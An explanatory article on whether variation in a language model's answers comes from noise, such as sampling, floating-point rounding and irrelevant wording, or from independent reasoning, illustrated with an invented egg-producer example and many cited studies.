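# Telling Noise from Independent Reasoning in a Neural Network

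## How a language model produces an answer, and the question its variation raises

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code, book travel or assess documents. Two people who ask the same model the same question may get different answers. Usually only the wording differs, but sometimes the substance does too, and occasionally the unusual answer is an objection or a moral view that nobody asked for. Such an answer may be a product of chance, or it may come from a process that could fairly be called reasoning. Researchers have several ways to investigate which explanation is right, but no accepted test can settle the question.

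In an invented example, an egg producer plans to put its hens in smaller cages and asks a language model to assess the plan, with instructions that favour it. Staff send the identical request 100 times. The model approves the plan in 88 runs and objects in the other 12 that the hens would suffer. Are those 12 objections noise, or do they come from independent reasoning?

The hen example is made up, but the behaviour is common enough that researchers have built tests for it. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) lists several. One of them, MANTA, embeds an animal-welfare issue in an ordinary-looking request, scores whether the model raises it unprompted, and then applies three rounds of pushback to test whether the model maintains its concern.

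### From the request to the next word

The model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit passes a number to units in the next layer, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training consists of adjusting the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input, change from one input to the next.

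Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, and it gets better at predicting how text continues. It also learns a lot about hens, cages and egg prices, and about how people argue over them. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones (reinforcement learning). An objection about hens could come from either stage. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on everyday advice questions with an animal angle, about food, clothing or pest control, made it express more concern for animals on 200 new prompts, while its answers to coding questions stayed normal.

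Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a single step of text generation in *The Token Not Taken*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. A mechanism called attention lets the list at each position take in information from earlier positions, so the list at the last position can reflect the whole request. The network uses that last list to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

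Nothing so far is random. In theory, a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, as Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, and designers add randomness on purpose in the next step, sampling. A program picks the next token at random according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the whole calculation starts again for the next one. (The alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token and can make text repetitive.) Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing the network as trying out lines of thought at random inside itself. A standard network applies the same layers in the same order every time, and when two runs on one prompt produce different text, the usual cause is the sampling.

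Many current models are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The model generates these steps, called the chain of thought, token by token, just as it generates the answer. For the question about the hens, it might write several hundred words on cage sizes and costs before reaching a verdict, with a new draw for every word.

### One draw, two answers

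Suppose the model's answer has begun "The plan", and the next token will almost certainly be "saves", "needs" or "hurts", which have scores of 3, 2 and 1. Softmax gives a token with score $z_i$ the probability $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. At a temperature of 1, the three tokens get probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

After "saves", the likely next word is "money", followed by an account of the savings and then approval, though we can suppose that 1% of these runs still end in an objection. After "needs" comes some condition, and 10% of runs end in an objection. After "hurts", the obvious next words are "the hens", and 97% of runs object by explaining how. The overall share of objections is then 0.665 × 0.01 + 0.245 × 0.10 + 0.090 × 0.97, or about 0.12, which matches the 12 objections in 100.

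The temperature moves that number a long way, even on the simplifying assumption that it affects only this one draw:

| Temperature | "saves" | "needs" | "hurts" | Objections in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | about 4 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | about 12 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | about 22 |

With greedy decoding the answer would open with "saves" every time, and the egg producer would almost certainly never see an objection at all.

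Real models have forks like this. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for them in GPT-3.5, now an old model. At each token in an answer, they substituted other tokens that the model had rated at least 5% likely and generated 30 new continuations from each. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model reached the actress's first name and produced the token "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, which is wrong. In an arithmetic problem, the outcome depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". Some tasks had more forks than others. Using only about 30 questions per task, the researchers' statistical model detected at least one abrupt shift in 63% of the questions in a letter-joining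 exercise, 27% of school mathematics problems and none of the questions about coin flips.

Reasoning models can write at length and backtrack, but an early error can still lead them to a wrong answer. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model the working from a correct solution as its first step, and its final accuracy was 94.8%. When they shifted the answer's value in that working by 1 or 10, accuracy fell to 28.5%.

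A draw can also change a model's reasoning while having little effect on its final answer. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced only the first token of a chain of thought and kept the next 199 unchanged. In the smallest of their three models, replacing an opening "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the average length of the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419. The share of correct answers fell from 88.6% to 86.3%.

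The model may not have had a view of the cages before it began to write. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the person has the chatbot regenerate that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had not chosen an object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a version of the game for classrooms. A model that writes an object down in a hidden chain of thought could stick to it, as Shanahan and colleagues note.

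Some evidence points the other way, at least for safety. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of reasoning models at the first token of the chain of thought. It predicted whether the model would refuse a request or comply with a balanced accuracy of up to 88%, where guessing would score 50%. The text of that first token predicted almost nothing. Once the first fifth of the chain was written, generating new continuations from that point seldom changed the outcome. So a model can write a long deliberation after the outcome is almost settled.

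That result does not explain the split over the hens. The classifier distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and many of them were presumably easy to classify. But all 100 hen runs start from the same request. Rounding aside, the activations before the first draw are therefore identical in every run, so whatever separates the 12 from the 88 must come from the draws.

The random draw explains why one run contains an objection and the next does not, but not why "hurts" had a 9% chance rather than one in a million, or what the network computed once the word was in the text. Those are questions about the whole spread of answers, which is why *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought is inadequate evidence about the computation behind it.

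### Five explanations

Five candidate explanations cover the 12 objections:

- Noise: only factors with no bearing on the question, such as the random seed that fixes the draws, lie behind the objections.
- A fixed artefact: some irrelevant feature of the set-up, say a form that lists "object" before "approve", tilts every run the same way.
- Retrieval: the model reproduces or blends what people have written about caged hens, without working anything out.
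- Following cues in the prompt: a phrase in the request, perhaps the word "responsible", invites a welfare concern, and the model supplies one.
- Independent reasoning: the model's own intermediate steps, responding to what a smaller cage does to a hen, produce a conclusion that did not come ready-made from the prompt, from memorised text or from a verdict that training had put there.

More than one of these can be true of the same answer. For example, a random draw may produce the word "hurts", and a good argument may follow from it. If developers trained a verdict into the model by fine-tuning it on animal welfare, that verdict is closest to retrieval and does not count as independent reasoning, however fluent the argument around it.

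*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) shows how cues and reasoning can be hard to separate. Models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used a little more fuel. One version of the instructions listed morality among the criteria for the crew's score, without defining it or mentioning animals, and another version left it out. Five of six reasoning models drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met when morality was listed, while all six drove over more than 84% when it wasn't. Repeat runs under the same instructions changed these rates by only a few percentage points. In the same encounter with a pig, Claude Haiku 4.5's chain of thought contained "A pig is a living creature" under one set of instructions and "just an obstacle" under the other.

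The cue explains most of that gap, and noise explains very little. But the cue did not mention animals, so something in the model had to connect "moral" with "pig". Haiku needed its chain of thought to make that connection. With the morality criterion present, it drove over 94.3% of the animals when reasoning was off and 4.5% when reasoning was on. The connection might come from a learned association between morality and kindness to animals, or from an inference. Brazilek and colleagues leave open whether the models spare animals to score well or because the criterion is a reminder that consequences matter.

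Subbarao Kambhampati, a prominent defender of the retrieval view and a computer scientist at Arizona State University, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He compares the chain of thought to muttering to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they help bring back something useful. Retrieval has to be defined broadly to cover a case like the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in May 2026, because there was no finished solution to copy. Kambhampati accepts the result and counts combining remembered pieces of argument into something new as retrieval, which makes it hard to separate retrieval from reasoning.

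If the 12 objections are noise, the egg producer should average over many runs or fix whatever makes the answers vary. If an objection is reasoned, the producer should consider it, because it may be right, and 88 approvals given under instructions that favour approval do little to refute it. If the objection turns out to be mistaken, averaging only hides the mistake, and someone has to find and correct the false premise or bad training example that caused it.

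## What noise is: randomness, rounding and irrelevant wording

Noise is variation in a model's output caused by factors that have no bearing on the question, such as a double space in the egg producer's request. A factor causes noise only if it varies across the answers being compared. Averaging over many runs helps with this variation, but an irrelevant factor that stays the same in every run produces a fixed artefact that averaging will not remove.

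The same influence can be noise or a fixed artefact, depending on how staff run the test. If the form always lists "object" before "approve" and the model leans towards whichever option comes first, all 100 answers are skewed towards "object". If staff shuffle the order each time, the lean becomes noise and roughly cancels out.

The most familiar source of noise is sampling, in which software draws the model's output at random. The draws depend on a starting number called a random seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. Operators can switch this randomness off. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from the variation that remains when it is off, which comes from the hardware and software that run the model.

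### Rounding, and why temperature zero is not enough

The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero. By convention, a temperature of zero means greedy decoding, so identical requests should get identical answers. In practice, they often get different answers because of the way computers add numbers.

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with three significant digits, where 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. For example, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8,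 and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format with low precision. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is 1.0078125. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and that number, so adding 1 to their sum rounds up to 1.0078125. If 1 is added earlier, each small number is rounded away separately and the total is 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

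A network adds up thousands of products for every number it computes, and differences in how these sums are rounded affect the scores for the next token. They usually don't change which token scores highest, but Yuan and colleagues show a pair of greedy runs in which they did. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". Each run then continued from a different text.

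The gap of almost six percentage points in the first run may have been the smallest the format allowed. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. A score lead of 0.125 makes a token $e^{0.125} \approx 1.133$ times as probable as its rival, which matches the ratio of 49.75% to 43.91% in the first run. If the scores were in that range, a change of one rounding step could turn the gap into a tie.

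Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes between two identical requests. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the many threads of a graphics processor (GPU), which can combine their results in different orders. But when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same result every time, to the last bit. This is evidence against the thread explanation, at least for matrix multiplication. The lab attributes the change to server load instead. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. When more people are using the service, the batch grows, the order of addition changes, and the egg producer's answer may change too.

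The lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, but it led to further differences in the text that followed.

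Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, but computation was slower. A test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for serving models. The method removes the effect of other people's requests, but a different GPU or software version can still change the answer.

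To measure how much such differences matter, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models, two of them reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model decoded greedily under 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. In FP32 the standard deviation was zero. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, though, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point. Its text varied far more than its score. In BF16 the wording differed between set-ups on over 90% of those 500 problems, against 2.2% in FP32. Running everything in FP32 would remove most of the variation, but it takes about twice the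 memory and time.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (September 2026) tested the effect of number format alone by running the same models on the same GPU in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. Across six models of up to 7 billion parameters, the two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts. When they ran the smallest model in FP32 throughout, its outputs always agreed.

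They also give an exact condition for a flip. Let $z(a)$ be the leading token's score in one format, $z(b)$ a rival's score, and $\Delta$ the change in a score on moving to the other format. The rival overtakes the leader when

$$\Delta(b) - \Delta(a) > z(a) - z(b),$$

that is, when rounding helps the rival by more than the leader's lead. For the smallest model, 59 of 100 mathematics problems produced different texts, and in 30 of those 59 the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts parted. The rounding error that built up inside the network was about as large for the problems where the texts agreed. What mattered most was how close the race was, although in the other 29 cases Du and colleagues attribute the flip to errors from earlier in the calculation.

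Outputs with different text can still give the same result. On a set of programming tasks, one model's BF16 and FP16 texts matched only 26.2% of the time, but the programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6% of tasks. Total scores can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. On 100 mathematics problems, the same model scored 27 in one format and 28 in the other, but 19 problems had switched between right and wrong. For a more accurate model of similar size, only 2% switched. For the hens, the measure should therefore be the number of changed verdicts, which will be lower than the number of changed texts.

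### Irrelevant wording and order

Rewording a request adds noise only if the change is irrelevant, so researchers need a criterion for irrelevance. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as irrelevant if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. They added typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks to standard test questions, and also paraphrased them. On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level change (a category that includes typos) lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. In a separate test of three word-level changes, a chain of thought helped only a little, reducing Claude's average loss from 2.79 points to 2.38.

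Small changes in the order of answer choices can also move models by up to eight places in a ranking, according to earlier work cited in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026).

The criterion is harder to apply to a moral question, which has no answer key. "Smaller cages" and "higher stocking density" may describe the same plan, but the second phrase obscures how the plan affects the hens, so a model that objects only to the first may be responding to a morally relevant fact.

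In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten value questions from an international survey to 12 models, varying the tone of the instructions (neutral, friendly or combative) and the description of the respondent. Changing the tone alone moved one model's position on a map of cultural values by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries on that map. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

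For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the spread across random seeds to the spread across wordings and divided by the spread between models. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. If all the models agree on a question, the divisor is small and even a steady model gets a high ratio, so a ratio above 1 does not mean the answers were random. Nguyen and Ahmad also told the models to answer without giving reasons, so the figures may not hold for a model that deliberates first.

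### Differences between training runs

Training also involves chance. A seed typically sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training text, so two networks with the same design and data can give different answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed made no difference, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More pairs than that differed on one question-answering test, and fewer did on a sentence-completion test. Changing the seed therefore sometimes changes a model's abilities and sometimes has little effect.

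The egg producer uses one trained model, whose training seed is already fixed. If that seed happened to bias the model against cages, the bias will be present in every run, so for the producer it is a fixed artefact. For a developer who trains ten copies and compares them, the same effect is noise. It is also harder to average away than sampling noise. Wang points out that each answer can have its own independent sampling draw, whereas a training seed affects a model's answers to many questions at once.

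### Splitting the variation into parts

Evaluators separate these sources with a result called the law of total variance. Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and let $Y$ be the answer and $W$ the wording of the question. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid W)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid W]).$$

The first term is the average variance among answers to the same wording. The second is the variance of the average answer across wordings. For a yes-or-no answer with a yes-rate of $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$.

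Suppose staff ask the model whether the producer should drop the cage plan, using two wordings equally often. One gets a yes 90% of the time and the other 10%. Overall, half the answers are yes, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each wording, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each wording's yes-rate is 0.4 away from the overall rate, so the variance between wordings is 0.4² = 0.16. The within-wording and between-wording variances add up to the total of 0.25.

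Now suppose that both wordings get a yes half the time. The total variance is again 0.25, but all of it lies within wordings. The pooled answers split evenly in both cases, but in the first the model answers each wording fairly consistently and its answer depends largely on the wording, while in the second the wording makes no difference and the answer depends on the random draw.

Someone has to judge whether the difference between the wordings is relevant, because the arithmetic cannot establish whether the 0.16 is noise. It is noise if the wordings differ only by a typo, but if one of them mentions that the hens will be unable to turn round, the model may be responding to a fact that matters. All 100 requests in the original test were identical, so the whole variance (0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11) lies within one wording, and the test doesn't measure the effect of rewording.

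Wang uses the same law with test questions in place of wordings. Wang calls the variance within a question "prediction noise" and the variance between questions "data noise", although a question's difficulty does affect the answer. (Researchers similarly split a model's errors into consistent and inconsistent parts.) When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging several answers per question made real differences between the models much easier to detect.

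Running each wording too few times exaggerates the effect of wording. Suppose staff try many wordings, five times each, and every wording has a true yes-rate of 0.5. The observed rates will still vary by chance, with a variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05, so a fifth of the total variance (0.25) will seem to come from wording when none of it does. Wang gives a correction that subtracts this excess. Without it, estimates of data noise from five answers per question were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

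With only one run per wording, the effect of wording can't be separated from the randomness of sampling. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once and found that changes of wording accounted for roughly half the variance in correctness for most open-weight models (those anyone can download) and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They treat such figures as upper bounds because some of that variation may come from sampling.

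In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times each. Differences between repeat runs accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 33.7% of the variance in how many there were. The choice of prompt accounted for 36.4% of the variance in originality and 4.2% of the variance in number. So even on one task, how noisy a model is depends on what the researcher scores.

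Messing extends the method to other factors, including the judge, a second model that grades the answers. For 141 responses to safety prompts, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. The usual standard errors, which ignore such choices, were 53% to 70% too small across the safety and political applications.

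More data can make this worse. In a comparison of chatbot answers, Messing computed 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and a single wording, and checked whether they contained the average over all judges and wordings. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% did, because the intervals had narrowed around the result of one set-up, including its fixed artefacts. Similarly, 10,000 identical requests about the hens would give a very precise objection rate, but only for one wording on one system.

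When measuring the effect of wording, the choice of which prompts count as the same question can matter more than any other factor. On the knowledge test MMLU, Messing found that wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. One further version of the instructions left out the request to answer with a letter, and many of its answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Romanou and colleagues put the share above half on the same test, but they measured whether individual answers changed, and their variations included typos and padding as well as paraphrases.

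### Two hard cases

A model can be consistent for a meaningless reason. Suppose the egg producer turns sampling off and uses batch-invariant software. "Saves" and "hurts" happen to tie exactly in BF16, and the software breaks ties by choosing the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, which is "hurts". The model then objects in 100 runs out of 100 because of the order of the vocabulary. Experiments by Du and colleagues show how this could happen in practice. Each number format reproduced its own outputs bit for bit, but the two formats disagreed on most prompts. Changing the format might therefore reveal a problem that repeating the request never would.

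A random draw can also determine which of two good arguments a model makes. Suppose one draw starts the chain of thought with costs and another starts it with the hens. The first chain works through feed, labour and egg prices, and ends in approval of the plan. The second works out how much room each hen would have, what she could no longer do in it, and whether the savings justify that, and ends in an objection. The variation between these runs is noise, because only the seed differs. But if every step in both chains responds to the facts of the plan, the objection is still reasoned, even though a random draw led to it.

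Joshi and colleagues go further and call variability the heart of artificial cognition. They base this partly on self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of thought and takes a vote on the final answer, which greatly improves results on school mathematics. Voting would not help if the sampled answers were unrelated to the problem, so a model can choose a chain of thought partly by chance and still do useful work in it. That work could still be retrieval, since voting among well-remembered solutions would also help.

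## What it would mean for reasoning to be the model's own

Suppose one of the 12 objections to the cage plan comes with a page of sensible argument. Anyone who calls the objection independent reasoning claims three things: that the model reasoned, that its reasoning produced the objection, and that the objection did not come ready-made from somewhere else. People often defend one of these claims and assume the other two.

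### Three separate claims

A model reasons if it gets from the request to its verdict through intermediate steps that depend on the content of what came before. For example, it might object to a smaller cage after working out that a hen would have no room to spread her wings, that this would distress her, and that the savings are too small to justify it. There would be evidence that the model had not reasoned this way if the objection survived a change that ought to remove it, such as making the cages larger, or disappeared when someone reworded the request without changing the facts.

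Reasoning is the model's own if the model carries out the steps itself and its answer depends on them. The steps can be in the chain of thought or in the activations. If someone alters a step that the answer should depend on and the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The reasoning is also not the model's own if a person did the work. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. A user who knows the right answer can keep prompting until the model produces it, and then credit the model.

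The conclusion is independent if it was not supplied by the prompt, by memorised text or by a trained-in verdict. The prompt and training can still supply material for it, since the request has to mention hens and the model has to have learned what hens are. But the objection isn't independent if it appears only when the request contains a hint, closely follows a pamphlet in the training text, or repeats a verdict that developers rewarded.

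By definition, independent reasoning requires all three claims to be true. It doesn't require consciousness. The reasoning also doesn't have to be good, since a model can reach a false conclusion independently or merely repeat a true one.

### Rival accounts of reasoning

Researchers disagree about what the word "reasoning" covers. For Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, it is a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the question to an answer. They quote the philosopher John Locke, who held that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it has to find other ideas to link them. In their notation, a system starts from an input $x$ and passes through a series of states,

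$$s_1 = f_1(x),\quad s_2 = f_2(s_1),\quad \dots,\quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1}),$$

and stops at the first state that meets a condition $H(x, s_k) = 1$, meaning that it has found what it was looking for. A program that always applies the same three operations has several steps but isn't searching. In a search, both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the system has found so far.

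Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two simpler ways of getting an answer right. Memorisation reproduces text almost word for word and tends to fail if the question is reworded. Comprehension relies on learned associations, which still work when the wording changes but need no chain of steps. One test question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and a model can choose "populated areas" because it associates that phrase with people. By this standard, many moral objections would not count as reasoning. "Small cages hurt hens" is a single association, and a model would have to do more with the details of the plan for its objection to count.

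A standard network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more steps for a harder problem within one pass. Nwadike and colleagues therefore look for reasoning in the chain of thought, which can grow as long as the problem requires. They ask whether the chain is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on, and whether it is valid, meaning that its steps are correct and consistent. They accept that chains of thought are often unfaithful and treat faithfulness as a property for researchers to measure and improve. But neither property establishes that the reasoning is independent. A model trained on thousands of worked objections to cages could produce a faithful and valid chain by following a memorized line of argument.

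Subbarao Kambhampati's alternative is approximate retrieval. A language model rebuilds text word by word from probabilities, which he argues makes it bad at storing text exactly and good at producing new mixtures. He contrasts approximate retrieval with principled reasoning, which can establish from first principles that a hunch is correct. He admits that the two are hard to tell apart, even in people. The first job candidate asked why manhole covers are round probably had to work it out, but a candidate today has probably read the answer.

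He proposes disguising the problem. His group gave GPT-4 planning puzzles about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30% of them. When they changed the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic, its performance collapsed, while conventional planning programs could still solve the puzzles easily. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result doesn't tell us much about current models. The test is still useful as a way to check the retrieval account, because a system that relies on familiar wording should struggle with new names, while one that follows the logic of the problem should cope.

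Reasoning models write much more before they answer, and Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask whether the prompt and this extra text lead to the solution in any logical way. They cite experiments in which models did well after training on incorrect or irrelevant chains. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that the chain is a learned addition to the prompt. If $T$ is the task and $A$ the added text, a useful addition is one for which

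$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solved} \mid T).$$

Any text that raises the probability works, even if a person can't find an argument in it. If the chain of thought sounds human, the model may be imitating habits of expression in its training text. On this view, "Wait, what about the hens?" isn't evidence that the model has reconsidered anything.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine, in discussing the unit distance proof, that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that humans don't use Lean, a program that checks proofs, when they reason. So he was also claiming that the work happened inside the model. He cited the published chain of thought as evidence, but OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. His colleague Jakub Pachocki is more cautious.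 The Decoder quotes him as calling what the models do "a form of reasoning" that need not be the same as human reasoning.

Outsiders can't easily check either statement. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found that only ten came with even a compressed summary of the model's attempts (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). Marcus objected that readers could not tell whether the model had produced its proofs in one go or by going back and forth with Lean (*Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, 2026). The phrase "like a human" also doesn't settle whether the written steps drive the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues note that people explain their thinking afterwards to teach or persuade, and that the explanation may reveal little about how they reached the conclusion.

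Bubeck told Quanta that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, partly agrees. Her example is Google's AlphaFold, which seems to work even though nobody understands the statistical associations it uses to predict protein structures. But she also wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where answers are hard to verify. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system to apply a procedure reliably, regardless of what people call that.

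No program can check a verdict on hen cages, so it is the kind of answer Mitchell worries about. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that a model which reaches correct answers for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new or ambiguous situations. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. Most existing evaluations would not reveal this because, according to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts*, they mainly check whether a model's verdicts match human ones.

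### Four cases that test the definition

Asked to prove that there is no largest prime number, a model will probably write out Euclid's proof, which is valid and appears in many textbooks. Each remembered line may cue the next, so changing one could disrupt the rest. A model can therefore pass a simple test of whether its steps matter while only retrieving the proof from memory. A better test is to alter the problem so that the standard proof no longer works, because a model that is reciting will tend to write that proof anyway.

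Suppose the egg producer writes "I'm proud of this plan", and the model approves it with a careful calculation of feed costs. The calculation may be correct, and the model may really have worked it out, but the verdict came from the producer's pride. Staff could test for this by changing the sentence to "I have doubts about this plan" and keeping the facts the same. If the verdict flips, it depended on the producer's wording. The instructions in the original test favoured the plan, so the 88 approvals need this check at least as much as the 12 objections do.

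**A role-played dissident.** Staff tell the model to answer as an animal-rights campaigner, and it objects to a plan for keeping hens in cages. The prompt supplied the opposition to cages, so that objection isn't independent. But suppose the model also works out from the dimensions in the plan that hens at the back could not reach the water. The instruction to play a campaigner may have made it look for problems, but it did not contain this one. The same answer can therefore include one conclusion that came from the prompt and another that the model reached itself, so it is better to judge the independence of each conclusion separately.

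**A lucky guess.** A model that answers "object" to a bad plan because of a random draw, with no working, has got the right answer without reasoning. A model that gets the right answer by following a strange rule is harder to classify. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models puzzles made of coloured grids and asked them to state the rule they had found. In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as code numbers, stated a rule that was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This happened to give the correct grid.

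The code numbers were arbitrary, so a rule based on them could easily fail elsewhere. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead ranked the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined, and nobody had supplied these odd rules. The rules may well be products of independent reasoning, even though they aren't the intended ones.

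### Campolo's questions about what matters

Michele Campolo, an independent researcher, has written about moral reasoning in AI since 2021. He wanted to know whether developers could steer a model by its own conclusions about what matters instead of by rules people give it. This would work only if the conclusions were reliable, so he asked whether the models' replies were "just noise". He reports about 20 to 30 exchanges, mostly from August to December 2025, with five systems: Perplexity's Deep Research, Grok 4 Expert, Gemini 3 Pro Thinking, Olmo 3 32B Think and Dolphin, a version of Mistral 24B that will explain how to build a bomb.

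In many of his prompts, Campolo told the model to take on the persona of a rational, unbiased philosopher who reasons from first principles and doesn't defer to majority opinion. He then asked it to decide whether some things matter and are worth doing something about. All five systems tended to answer yes, based on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. They gave similar answers when he had them compare an argument for nihilism, the view that nothing matters, with an argument against it. The order of the arguments did not seem to explain the result.

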